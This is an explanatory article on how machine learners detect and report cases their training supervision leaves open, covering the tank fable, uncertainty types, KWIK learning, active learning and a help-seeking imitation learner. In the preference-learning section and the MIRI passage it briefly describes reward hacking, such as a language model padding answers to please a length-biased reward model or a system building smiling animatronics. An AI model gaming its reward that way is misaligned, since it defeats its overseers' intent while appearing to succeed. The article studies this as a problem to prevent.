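# Machine learners that report when their supervision is too thin to trust

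## What it means for training data to leave the right behavior open

A machine learning system learns its behavior from supervision, which can be labels on photographs, demonstrations of a task, judgments that one answer is better than another, or numerical rewards. The supervisor is the person or system that provides this supervision and can provide more. A system can match all of its supervision and still have no basis for its next action, because the supervision didn't cover the kind of case it now faces. Researchers have proposed many ways for a system to detect and report this. It can ask the supervisor for more information (a query), decline to answer or act (abstain), or flag the case for someone to check.

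### The tank classifier

The standard illustration is a fable in which the US Army trained a neural network to pick out photographs of woods with tanks hidden among the trees. The network did very well, even on photos that the researchers had kept out of training, but it failed on a new batch. Somebody eventually noticed that the network had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because every tank photo was taken on a sunny day and every photo of empty woods on a cloudy one.

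The tank story is probably untrue. The essayist Gwern, who collected decades of retellings in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, found no primary source for any of them. The versions contradict each other on almost everything, including whose tanks they were and whether the tanks were photographed in sunny or cloudy weather. The story likely began with a remark that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered making at a talk in Los Angeles around 1963. He suggested that the speaker's network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, and there is no sign that anyone confirmed it.

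The logic holds up anyway, and it fits in a small table.

| Photo | Rule A: "tank" if a tank is present | Rule B: "tank" if the picture is bright | Supervisor's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: tank, sunny | tank | tank | tank |
| Training: no tank, cloudy | no tank | no tank | no tank |
| New: tank, cloudy | tank | no tank | none yet |

Both rules get every training photo right, so the labels give no reason to prefer either one. They disagree only on the new photo. A case is underdetermined when rules that fit the supervision equally well give different answers on it, as they do on the cloudy tank.

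Whether the training data leave a case open depends on which rules the learner can consider, a set called its hypothesis class. If that class held only rules about brightness, Rule A would be missing, no rule in the class would contradict Rule B on the cloudy tank, and the learner would have no sign of trouble. Realizability is the assumption that the class contains the true rule. A class can also be too large. If it contains every conceivable rule, then every new photo is underdetermined, because some absurd rule will fit all the labels and make an exception of that photo. Any workable method has to limit itself to reasonable rules somehow.

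*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) retells the tank fable and adds a similar case with a named source. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich described a classifier in his laboratory that identified bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. It was relying on the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied with the day the lab made them.

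Gwern thinks the fable exaggerates the danger. Engineers now routinely brighten, darken and crop their training photos, and they start from networks that have already learned from huge and varied collections, so a network would rarely end up relying on brightness alone. Gwern also points to a 2011 comparison in which a car classifier fell from 57% accuracy on its own image collection to 36% on another, which is a real loss but far from useless. That seems right about photographs. But darkening the training photos works because an engineer suspected beforehand that brightness could be a problem. It amounts to extra supervision about brightness, and it doesn't help with differences that nobody thought of.

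### Four things that are easy to confuse

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more supervision would remove. The cloudy tank is an example because labeling one photo of it would eliminate Rule A or Rule B.

Aleatoric uncertainty remains no matter how much supervision a learner gets. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no extra data will improve on a forecast of 50% heads. When the supervision comes from people, the usual cause is real disagreement. If half of all raters find a joke funny and half don't, a thousand more raters will just confirm the split. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a widely cited introduction to the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty. The distinction matters in practice because a learner wastes any query it makes to reduce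 aleatoric uncertainty.

Novelty is a property of the input alone. A tank on a sunlit beach looks like nothing in the training set, yet Rules A and B both give "tank", so the choice between those two rules gives the learner no reason to ask about it. A detector for unfamiliar pictures would flag it unnecessarily. The detector might also miss the cloudy tank, because woods, clouds and tanks all appear in the training photos and only the combination is new.

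A request can also be ambiguous. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, use the question "Who won the race?" A system that knew the winner of every race in history still couldn't answer, because it can't tell which race the user means. The remedy is a clarifying question rather than more training. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, call this underspecification uncertainty and argue that systems that converse with users need it as a separate category. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) examines this category in agents, language models that carry out tasks over many steps. It notes that agents tend to be overconfident, which weakens any signal based on their confidence.

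Vashurin and colleagues turn the separation into arithmetic. They measure uncertainty as entropy, written H, which is zero bits for a sure thing and one bit for a fair coin. Let θ stand for one candidate model and z for one thing the user might have meant. Then q(z,θ) is that model's forecast once the meaning is fixed, q(θ) is its average forecast over all the meanings, and q is the average over all the models as well. The total splits into three:

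H(q) = E[H(q(z,θ))] + E[KL(q(z,θ) ‖ q(θ))] + E[KL(q(θ) ‖ q)]

E is an average, and KL measures how far one forecast is from another. The first term is the aleatoric uncertainty that remains once the meaning is clear. The middle term is the uncertainty that a clarification would remove, and the last is the epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose the user could equally well mean either of two races, and every candidate model gives Ann as the certain winner of one and Bo of the other. The overall forecast is 50–50, which is one bit of uncertainty, all of it in the middle term. The cloudy tank example also has one bit if Rules A and B are equally plausible, but there the request is clear and the models disagree, so the uncertainty is all in the last term. Although the total is the same, the remedy in the first case is to ask the user what they meant, and in the second it is to get another label. If the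 uncertainty is all in the first term, neither remedy helps, and the only way to avoid the risk is to abstain.

The separation has some experimental support. Vashurin and colleagues tested how well each term identified underspecified questions, measured by how often an underspecified question got a higher value than a clear one (50% is chance). On conversational questions that had lost some of their information, the clarification term scored 77–79% and the other two scored 52–58%, but total uncertainty without the split scored 73–78%. The split helped more on a collection of ordinary ambiguous questions, where total uncertainty was at chance and the clarification term scored 60–67%. A system relying on that term would still miss many ambiguous requests and query many clear ones.

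Researchers define epistemic uncertainty in different ways, so two methods can both claim to measure it and measure different things. Kirchhof and colleagues imagine a learner that has narrowed everything down to two models, one certain of "yes" and one certain of "no", as in the tank table. Its epistemic uncertainty is the maximum possible if defined as disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if defined by how many models remain, since only two are left. If defined by distance from the training data, it depends on how many similar photos the learner has seen. Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can also be hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which measures of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so a system using both would get nearly the same ordering of cases from each. Whichever definition is used, the labels in the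 tank table still leave the cloudy tank open.

### Why good calibration doesn't help

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system handles in use and those it was trained on, written P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y), where x is the input and y the correct label. Coverage is how well the training data represent the cases in which people will use the system. A shift can be invisible in the inputs because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) notes, their distribution can stay the same while their relationship to the labels changes. A shift doesn't prove that the system will fail, since much depends on which features changed.

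A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% probability turn out right. The tank case shows why calibration protects against misplaced confidence only on familiar data.

Suppose a calibration test uses 1,000 photos from the same two days as the training set, half of tanks in sunshine and half of woods under clouds, and clerical errors have flipped one label in a hundred. A network that assigns a 99% chance of "tank" to bright photos and 1% to dim ones is perfectly calibrated on this test. So is a network that detects actual tanks and uses the same percentages. The test can't distinguish them because they agree on every photo in it, but for a photo of a tank under clouds, the first network outputs 1% and the second 99%. Adding one such photo to the test would raise the first network's average calibration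 error by only about a tenth of a percentage point, too little to notice.

One way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble of several models on the same task and measure how much they disagree. This works if some models rely on tanks and others on brightness, but if they all rely on brightness, they will agree with one another and all be wrong.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a real example from speech recognition. Systems of the time, trained on small standard datasets, did badly on noisy or accented speech and were usually overconfident in their wrong transcriptions. If they had given those transcriptions a low probability, they could at least have handed them to a person.

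### Learning from preferences

Much of the supervision behind language models consists of preference data. A rater sees a prompt x and two answers, y and y′, and picks the better one. Developers train a reward model on these choices, which gives each answer a score r(x, y), and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. *RewardUQ* (2026) sets out the usual link between scores and choices, which goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952:

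p(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If one answer scores 2.0 and the other 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that raters will pick the first answer 82% of the time. Only the difference counts, so scores of 7.0 and 5.5 would give the same 82%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices likely. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, here about 0.20 if the rater picked the first answer and 1.70 if the second.

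The tank problem also arises when a reward model is trained on pairs of answers. Suppose that in every training pair the more accurate answer was also the longer one. "Prefer accuracy" and "prefer length" then fit the data equally well, so the data don't determine whether a short accurate answer should beat a long wrong one. The stakes are higher than with photographs, because the language model is trained to produce whatever scores well. If the reward model has learned to prefer length, the language model will learn to pad its answers, an example of what researchers call reward hacking.

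A single probability also doesn't show why the reward model is uncertain. A prediction of 50% might mean that raters are split on the pair, or that the model had too little training data to predict their preference. *RewardUQ* therefore studies reward models that put a range around each score. If the two scores above were uncertain by 1.0 in either direction, the difference could lie anywhere from −0.5 to 3.5, and the predicted preference anywhere from 38% to 97%. A range that wide is a reason to collect another judgment, but there is little reason to pay for one when the range is narrow, even if it is centered on 50%.

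### How the problem entered AI safety

AI safety researchers came to this problem through a worry about teaching machines human values. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagined a training set that labels scenes of happy people as good and scenes of needless suffering as bad. The simplest rule that fits might assign value to human-shaped things that look happy, and a powerful system could then score well by building cheap smiling animatronics. They wanted a system that finds the dimensions on which its training set gives no information and asks its operators about them, which they called "ambiguity identification". The longer name that later writers use, "inductive ambiguity identification", comes from Taylor and colleagues, who credit the 2014 work for it.

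A learner that finds the gaps in its training data must also judge which ones matter, since a training set leaves countless dimensions open and hardly any of them are important. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) describes a hypothetical system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation. The programmers lose interest long before it asks whether the happy-looking things need to have brains.

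Taylor and colleagues described this problem for ordinary machine learning in 2016. They wanted classifiers that notice when the training data leave a new case "highly under-determined" and that query the user only when necessary. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk on the same agenda, gives the example of a classifier that has seen only house cats and dogs and so has no way to work out that people count wild cats as cats.

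Amodei and colleagues approached the problem from engineering in the same year. Their running example is a cleaning robot that moves from a factory floor to an office, where it uses harsh chemicals on the carpet or tries to wash someone's pet with soap. They wanted a model that often performs well on the new distribution and that detects when it is performing badly, so that it can act conservatively or ask a human. They also noted that detection doesn't settle what to do next, because it may be unclear what question to ask, and in an emergency there may be no time to ask one.

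Taylor and colleagues considered the underlying technical challenge the same in both papers, but the standards differ a great deal. "Often performs well" allows for mistakes, while the MIRI group had in mind guarantees that a system makes no significant mistakes after some period. A method that looks excellent by the first standard can therefore have no hope of meeting the second.

Researchers have since taken five broad positions on where a warning signal should come from and whether to believe it. One group would have the learner keep every rule that fits the supervision and ask whenever those rules disagree. The best-known form of this idea is "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning. A second group, accepting that nobody can list all the rules inside a large neural network, estimates the network's uncertainty instead, often with an ensemble, to decide which cases to have labeled. A third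 trains language models to express uncertainty in words or decline to answer. A fourth measures how well the training data cover the case at hand, with tools such as conformal prediction, which outputs a set of plausible labels instead of one. A fifth, more skeptical group argues that any such signal comes from the same training or assumptions that may be at fault, so it can fail exactly where people need it.

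## Keeping every rule that fits the data and asking when they disagree

A learner can catch underdetermined cases most directly by keeping every rule in its hypothesis class that fits all the labels so far. Researchers call this set the version space, a term from Tom Mitchell's work in the late 1970s. The learner answers only when all the rules in it agree, and otherwise asks the supervisor.

If the true rule was in the class at the start and the labels are correct, no label can have eliminated it. The true rule is therefore among the surviving rules, so when they all agree, the learner's answer is right. This argument doesn't require the new case to resemble the training data, so it covers the cloudy tank as well as the sunny ones.

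Cohn, Atlas and Ladner turned the idea into a procedure for active learning, in which the learner chooses which cases the supervisor labels. Their learner goes through unlabeled cases one at a time and requests a label only if at least two surviving rules disagree about the case. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, calls this roughly the least one could expect of an active learner. The learner never requests a label it could have worked out, but it doesn't try to find the most useful case to ask about.

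### Questions that halve the possibilities

In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) looked for the most useful question to ask. Their simplest example is a guessing game in which the hidden rule is a cutoff somewhere between 0 and 1. Numbers above the cutoff get a "yes" and numbers below it get a "no", so the version space is the gap between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". Asking about the middle of the gap halves it whatever the answer, and 20 such questions narrow it to less than a millionth of the range. After 20 labels on random numbers, the gap still averages one eleventh of the range, because most of those numbers fall outside the gap, where the learner could have supplied the label itself.

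For more complicated rules, it is impractical to calculate the size of the version space, let alone find the question that halves it. Seung and colleagues proposed that the learner instead draw several rules at random from the version space, as a committee, and ask about a case on which the committee splits evenly. This comes closer to exact halving as the committee grows.

They tried it on perceptrons, simple models that add up weighted inputs and answer "yes" if the total is positive. With randomly chosen training cases, the error fell in inverse proportion to the number of labels, but when a committee chose the cases, it eventually fell exponentially. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) proved in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* that two committee members are enough for the error to fall exponentially, provided the average information from each question stays above some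 positive amount.

However, the committee of two did about as well as random selection until the number of labels passed roughly the number of weights in the perceptron. Good questions also become scarce as the learner improves, because the committee's two members agree on nearly every example. The time needed to find one grows as the inverse of the error, so it takes about ten times as long at 1% error as at 10%.

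### How much disagreement is left

How many labels this kind of learning needs depends on how widely the nearly correct rules can disagree. In 2007 Hanneke introduced a measure of this, the disagreement coefficient θ. It uses two definitions:

- B(h, r) is the set of rules that differ from the rule h on at most a fraction r of cases.
- DIS(V) is the set of cases on which at least two rules in V give different answers.

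If h is the true rule and P is the share of all cases, then

θ = the largest value of P(DIS(B(h, r))) / r over all r > 0 (strictly, the supremum)

In the guessing game, the rules within 1% of the truth are the cutoffs up to 0.01 away on either side. They disagree only inside a strip of width 0.02, so the ratio is 2, and it never gets higher. A learner that has narrowed its rules down this far has to ask about only 2% of new cases.

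Rules that give "yes" only between two points a and b are harder to learn. Hanneke shows that θ for these rules is the larger of 4 and 1/(b − a), so it is 100 if the "yes" region covers 1% of the line. A rule that puts a tiny "yes" region somewhere else is wrong on only about 1% of cases. Nearly correct rules can therefore disagree about any case, and the learner has to ask about almost every case until it finds its first "yes". This makes it hard to learn about a rare hazard from a handful of questions.

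With the Cohn, Atlas and Ladner procedure, the number of labels needed to reach error ε grows roughly as θ·d·log(1/ε), where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich the hypothesis class is. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025), which applies version spaces to learning reward functions, gives roughly d/ε for randomly chosen labels. Ignoring constants, reaching 1% error takes about 9d labels if θ is 2, compared with 100d for random selection. If θ is 100, the procedure takes about 460d labels and loses its advantage.

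Theorists are still working out θ for common hypothesis classes. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) derives an upper bound on θ for decision trees, which classify a case through a series of simple tests.

All these results concern average error on cases from a fixed distribution that the learner can sample in advance. Taylor and colleagues considered the assumption of a fixed distribution far too strong for the systems they had in mind. For example, once an army knows that a tank classifier is in use, it may disguise its tanks. Taylor and colleagues wanted a guarantee that holds even when new cases depend on what the system does, and they named KWIK learning as a precedent.

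### The "knows what it knows" protocol

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, set out the protocol as a game between a learner and an environment that may be as unhelpful as possible:

1. Both sides know the hypothesis class H, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ.
2. The environment picks the true rule h* from H and keeps it secret.
3. In each round the environment picks an input x, and the learner outputs either a prediction or the symbol ⊥, which means "I don't know".
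4. Every prediction must be within ε of the correct value h*(x). A single worse prediction makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ.
5. After a ⊥, the learner observes the correct value, possibly with noise. After a prediction it observes nothing.
6. The number of times the learner outputs ⊥ must stay below a bound B(ε, δ), however long the run lasts. Ideally this bound is a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H.

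The accuracy requirement stops the learner from guessing, and the bound in step 6 stops it from answering "I don't know" forever. Older learning-theory frameworks are less demanding. In the "probably approximately correct" framework, the inputs come from a fixed distribution. In the mistake-bound framework, the inputs can be adversarial, as in KWIK, but the learner may make a limited number of errors and finds out about each one.

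If H is finite and the labels have no noise, the learner can keep the version space and output ⊥ to request a label whenever the surviving rules disagree. This is the enumeration algorithm, and it makes at most |H| − 1 queries, where |H| is the number of rules in the class. Each query eliminates at least one rule, because the surviving rules give different answers and at most one answer can be correct. The true rule is never eliminated, so there can be at most |H| − 1 eliminations and therefore at most |H| − 1 queries. Every prediction is correct, because the learner predicts only when all the surviving rules agree, and the true rule is among them.

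Li and colleagues illustrate this with the example of a bar. One patron starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is present too, and the learner must predict from the guest list whether there will be a fight. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible guest lists, and a learner that memorized outcomes might have to ask about every one. But there are only 90 ways to choose an instigator and a peacemaker, so the enumeration algorithm asks at most 89 times.

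### Why ordinary regression can stay on the wrong path

The same reasoning works when the class is infinite. In another example from Li and colleagues, an agent repeatedly crosses a small network and tries to take the lowest-cost of three paths. Each edge has three known features, and its cost is their weighted sum, with hidden weights w = [1, 2, 0]. An edge with features [1, 1, 1] therefore costs 3. The agent sees an edge's cost only when it crosses that edge.

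The agent first takes the middle path because it has the fewest edges. It learns that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1. A natural choice of weights for ordinary regression is then [1, 1, 1], which fits both observations perfectly.

| Path | Edges | True cost | Regression's estimate | What the data imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | four [1, 1, 1], two [0, 0, 1] | 12 | 14 | unknown |
| Middle | four [1, 1, 1], one [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 | 13 |
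| Bottom | four [1, 1, 1], one [0, 1, 1], one [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 | 14 |

(Li and colleagues print 15 for the bottom path at one point, but their own derivation gives 14.)

The agent follows the regression and takes the middle path again. It sees the same costs, the estimate still fits perfectly, and nothing prompts it to try the top path, which has a lower cost. It can repeat this forever without mispredicting the cost of any edge it crosses.

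A KWIK learner works out which costs the data determine. The observations fix the first weight at 1 and the sum of the other two at 2, so the version space consists of all weights of the form [1, 2 − t, t], where t can be any number. The cost of [0, 1, 1] is 2 whatever t is, because [0, 1, 1] = [1, 1, 1] − [1, 0, 0], and the agent has already crossed those two edges, at costs of 3 and 1. The cost of [0, 0, 1] is t, and no combination of the observed edges produces that edge. So the learner can predict the cost of the bottom path without having taken it, and can tell that the data don't determine the cost of the top one.

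It then provisionally assumes that the unknown edge costs nothing, so the top path looks worth trying. After one trip, the learner knows that t is 0 and can predict every cost exactly. With d features, this method takes a suboptimal path at most d times. Trying the unknown path is reasonable here because a bad trip adds only a little to the total cost, but it would be too risky for a learner whose mistakes are permanent.

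### What the guarantee costs

Noise makes the guarantee much more expensive. Suppose the learner has to estimate the probability that a biased coin comes up heads, and each ⊥ lets it see one toss. Li and colleagues show that it needs

(1 / 2ε²) · ln(2/δ)

tosses. To be within 0.05 of the true probability with 95% confidence, so that ε and δ are both 0.05, it needs 200 × 3.69, or 738. Tightening ε to 0.01 raises the number to 18,445. The learner does at least stop asking at that point, even though the next toss is as unpredictable as ever, so it doesn't keep spending queries on aleatoric uncertainty.

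Real problems involve many unknown probabilities, each like the bias of a coin. An agent in a world with 100 states and 10 actions may need to learn, for each state and action, the probability of landing in each of the 100 states, which is 100,000 probabilities. If it treats them as separate coins and wants the same overall confidence, it needs about 3,041 observations for each one, or about 304 million in the worst case. This might be acceptable in a simulator, where the agent gets observations by acting, but no supervisor could answer that many questions.

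Some classes of rules can require many queries from a KWIK learner even without noise. One example is the class of rules that require every condition in some subset of n conditions to hold, such as "approve if conditions 3, 7 and 12 are met". A learner that may make mistakes can guess "no" whenever it is unsure and will learn the rule after at most n + 1 errors. A KWIK learner can't guess, so it may need on the order of 2^(n/2) queries or more.

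Suppose every case the learner meets satisfies exactly half of the conditions, and the right answer is always "no". Each "no" eliminates only the rules whose conditions that case fully satisfies. With 40 conditions, that is about a million rules out of a trillion, so the learner can keep asking questions for a very long time, even though the learner that guesses "no" would have been right every time.

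jessicat (2016), in *Reliable prediction*, describes the rules as a panel of experts, where the learner answers only if all the experts with a good record are within ε of each other. With 100 experts this is easy, but she notes that it is hard to prove that KWIK learning works for anything more complicated than a small panel or a class of linear predictors. Neural networks are far outside that range. Ensembles keep the idea of a committee, but a handful of trained networks is no substitute for the complete version space that the proof relies on.

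### When the true rule is missing

Everything so far has assumed realizability, and the guarantee fails without it. Suppose the true edge costs in the network weren't a weighted sum, and the second and third features together triggered a toll of 5 that the learner's class couldn't represent. If the toll didn't apply to the edges on the middle path, the learner would still subtract 1 from 3 and predict a cost of 2 for [0, 1, 1], without reporting any uncertainty.

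The enumeration algorithm can detect that the true rule was never in its class only when a label contradicts every surviving rule, leaving the version space empty. But the learner gets labels only by asking for them, which it does only when its surviving rules disagree. A learner with only brightness rules may well narrow them down to one without meeting a contradiction, and after that it never asks for the label that would have exposed the error.

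The formal definition has the same gap. If the true rule is outside the class, Li and colleagues still require the limit on queries to hold but drop the accuracy requirement, so the only guarantee is that the learner will eventually stop asking. They listed adapting KWIK to this situation as an open problem.

One reply is to make the class bigger. Li and colleagues give a method for combining several classes that runs a separate learner for each and outputs ⊥ if any learner does or if their predictions differ. With k classes and no noise, disagreements between learners add at most k − 1 queries to the total that the learners need separately. This small addition is a good argument for including any family of rules that seems remotely plausible, but the method doesn't help when the true rule belongs to a family that nobody thought of.

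Another reply is to accept that every rule in the class is somewhat wrong. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relaxed the definition to allow for this and showed that a learner that is efficient under the relaxed definition still yields an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm. But they found that learning can be substantially slower, even on simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions even for linear rules, which are among the few classes that ordinary KWIK handles well.

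Active learning has handled imperfect classes and noisy labels more successfully, but by offering weaker guarantees. Hanneke analyzed algorithms that aim for the lowest error achievable in the class rather than zero error. He proved that, under certain conditions on the noise, they outperform labeling randomly chosen examples whenever the disagreement coefficient is finite. He also gave a procedure that searches increasingly rich classes and converges to the lowest error achievable in any of them. These results, too, bound only the average error on a fixed distribution.

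The objection seems decisive for anything like human values, because nobody can write down a class of rules and be confident that it contains the true one. It is much weaker in narrow domains where people already know the form of the rule and lack only the details.

### Questions that never reach the rival idea

Another objection is that the learner may not ask about the right rule even if it is in the class. Brightness is very simple, so an active learner given the tank photos might begin by looking for the exact cutoff between bright and dim. It would show the supervisor gray images at intermediate light levels. The supervisor, not knowing what the learner is trying to find out, would label each one "no tank". The learner would conclude that only very sunny pictures count as tanks and consider the matter settled. Twenty questions chosen this way would locate the cutoff to within a millionth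 of the brightness range but would not show whether the supervisor cared about brightness at all.

The halving strategy encourages this because it ranks questions by how many rules the answer eliminates. If the class has a million brightness cutoffs and one rule about tanks, the most efficient questions are about cutoffs. A related problem, mentioned by jessicat, is that active learners often ask "weird" questions that aren't really informative. One remedy is to restrict them to questions from a realistic model of what people ask.

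KWIK handles this better because the learner doesn't choose its cases. It keeps the tank rule in the version space until a label rules it out, so it has to ask when a photo of a tank under clouds turns up. Li and colleagues' method for combining classes works the same way in a numerical example. One learner assumes that the output is the distance from x to some unknown point, and the other assumes that the output lies on a straight line. After seeing that 2 gives 2 and 8 gives 4, each learner has only one rule left. For an input of 1, the first predicts 3 and the second predicts 5/3. Because the predictions differ, the combined learner asks, and the answer, 3, eliminates the straight line.

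A learner of this kind can therefore find out that the supervisor had a different idea in mind, as well as where the boundary of its first idea lies. But it asks only when a revealing case turns up, which may be long after people have started relying on the system. Both ideas also have to be in the class, so this answer to the boundary objection still depends on realizability. Taylor and colleagues point to an active learning method that might give the warning earlier, in which the learner can ask the supervisor for a counterexample to its current rule. This speeds up learning exponentially in some cases. A supervisor shown the rule "bright means tank" would presumably find a counterexample quickly, but finding one is much harder if the rule is a neural network that nobody can read.

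### STAND, a recent descendant

Version spaces are still used where the rules are simple and a person provides the labels. In *STAND*, Weitekamp, Smith and colleagues (2024) built a learner for systems that people teach by demonstrating a task and then grading the system's attempts. The grades help the learner work out the "if" part of each if-then rule. *STAND* appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

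A single mistaken grade can eliminate the true rule from a classic version space and leave it empty. Classic version spaces are also impractical for rules that contain an "or". STAND uses decision trees instead. An ordinary tree-building algorithm chooses the single best test at each step, such as "is feature 4 present?" STAND keeps every test that scores within 10% of the best one. This could produce an enormous number of trees, so tests that lead to the same subset of training examples share a single branch from there on. According to *AI2T* (2024), which uses STAND to build tutoring software, the result contains essentially every good decision tree for the data and takes only slightly longer to compute than one tree.

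To judge a new case, STAND multiplies two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how much the candidate trees agree on how to sort the case. The other depends on whether the groups the case lands in have the same label, and on how many features it has out of those that all the training examples in the groups share. A case can therefore get a low score even if no tree predicts the opposite label. Unlike ordinary probabilities, STAND's scores for "yes" and "no" don't have to add up to 1, so both can be low at once.

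Weitekamp and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 400 features, most of them irrelevant, and 100 training examples. They also measured how often a new example brought back an error the learner had already corrected, which is frustrating for a teacher who thinks the error is fixed.

| Method | Accuracy after 100 examples | Wrong "yes" answers that came back, per update |
|---|---|---|
| STAND | 92.8% | 2.2% |
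| Single decision tree | 88.6% | 7.3% |
| XGBoost (trees trained in sequence) | 84.8% | 3.4% |
| Neural network | 56.7% | 3.3% |
| Random forest (100 trees) | 56.2% | 2.4% |
| VSSM (an older version-space method) | 55.5% | 0.04% |

The STAND figures are for a variant that corrects for patterns seen in only a few examples. Without the correction its accuracy was 90.0%, so most of its lead over a single tree came from the correction. The random forest also combines many trees, but it did far worse, perhaps because each tree trains on a random sample that can leave out the crucial examples. On three more realistic tasks, a dice game and two kinds of arithmetic tutoring, STAND was more than 99.4% accurate after 25 examples. It was perfect in 39 of 40 runs of the game, but in only 16 of 40 runs of multi-column addition.

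STAND's certainty scores were the more unusual result. When it gave a "yes" with full certainty on the artificial data, it was right 99.71% of the time, while the other methods' stated probabilities were much less accurate. During training, 60–70% of the notable changes in its scores were toward the correct answer, compared with little more than half for the others. STAND also benefited more than the other methods from choosing its own examples, but only for about the first 20. After that, its benefit was similar to XGBoost's.

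An accuracy of 99.71% still means about one error in 345 fully certain answers, and under the KWIK rules a single error would make the run a failure. The test also favored the learner. A program with access to the right answers did the grading instead of human teachers, and realizability was guaranteed because the hidden rules in the artificial data were combinations of "and" and "or" that a decision tree can represent exactly.

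## Asking for help in a world where mistakes cannot be undone

The agent that Li and colleagues sent across a network could safely try an unknown path, because the worst outcome was one trip along a poor route. Many real actions can have worse consequences. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a language-model agent with access to tools can delete a record, submit a form or send money, and that taking such a step early can limit which corrections are possible later.

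*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem of irreversible mistakes with a puzzle called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It can't safely try one to find out, because the choice is permanent. Most learning theory avoids the puzzle by assuming that agents can recover from any error or periodically return to the start, like a self-driving program that gets a new car after every crash.

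A supervisor who knows which action is safe also solves the problem, if the agent asks before it acts. But it is hard for the agent to recognize when to ask without asking so often that the supervisor does the whole job.

### Acting only on what the models agree on

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner that imitates a supervisor in a world that never resets. The supervisor may act partly at random, so the learner can't discard a model of the supervisor after one surprise, as a version space would. It keeps weights instead:

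1. The learner starts with a list of models of the supervisor. Each model gives every action a probability in every situation, and each has a starting weight, called its prior.
2. Whenever the supervisor acts, the learner multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. The result is the posterior. The learner's own actions don't count as evidence.
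3. It ranks the models by weight and shortlists each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the models above it.
4. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any shortlisted model gives it, and takes the action with that probability.
5. These minimums usually sum to less than 1. With the leftover probability, the learner asks the supervisor to choose the action.

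Suppose four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, and α is 0.1. The first model always qualifies. The second also qualifies because it has a third of the combined weight of the top two. The third has only about 8% of the combined weight of the top three, and the fourth has 2% of the total, so neither qualifies. Lowering α to 0.05 would include the third model and make the learner more cautious.

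Suppose there are two possible actions, and two shortlisted models give them probabilities of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). The lowest probabilities for the two actions are 0.4 and 0.3, so the learner takes the first action 40% of the time, takes the second 30% of the time, and asks for help the remaining 30%. If both models gave (0.5, 0.5), the minimums would sum to 1, and the learner would choose between the actions with equal probability and never ask. The learner therefore asks only because the models disagree, not because the supervisor's own choices are random (aleatoric uncertainty).

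The minimum makes the learner safe. If the true model of the supervisor is on the shortlist, the minimum for an action can't be higher than the supervisor's real probability of taking it. If the supervisor would never take an action, that probability is zero, so the learner never takes it either.

For other actions, the match is imperfect while the learner still asks for help. If (0.4, 0.6) is the true model in the example, the supervisor would take the first action 40% of the time. The learner takes it 40% of the time by itself, and the supervisor chooses it in 40% of the cases where the learner asks, which adds 12 percentage points for a total of 52%. Small distortions like this can add up in a world without resets, so Cohen and colleagues had to prove that they stay under control.

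### What the imitator guarantees

Their main results are easier to follow in words than in symbols:

- The probability that the true model ever drops off the shortlist is at most α divided by its prior weight.
- Queries become rare. If the learner's probability of asking at each step is cubed, the cubes have a finite expected sum, however long it runs. A probability that fell as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far, would satisfy this, and it would mean about 200 queries in the first 10,000 steps.
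- As long as the true model stays on the shortlist, the learner's behavior converges to the supervisor's.
- The difference between how events unfold under the learner and under the supervisor, measured by KL divergence, grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the difference per step shrinks toward zero.
- If an event would be extremely unlikely with the supervisor in charge, it is also unlikely with the learner in charge.

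The last two results also require the world to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

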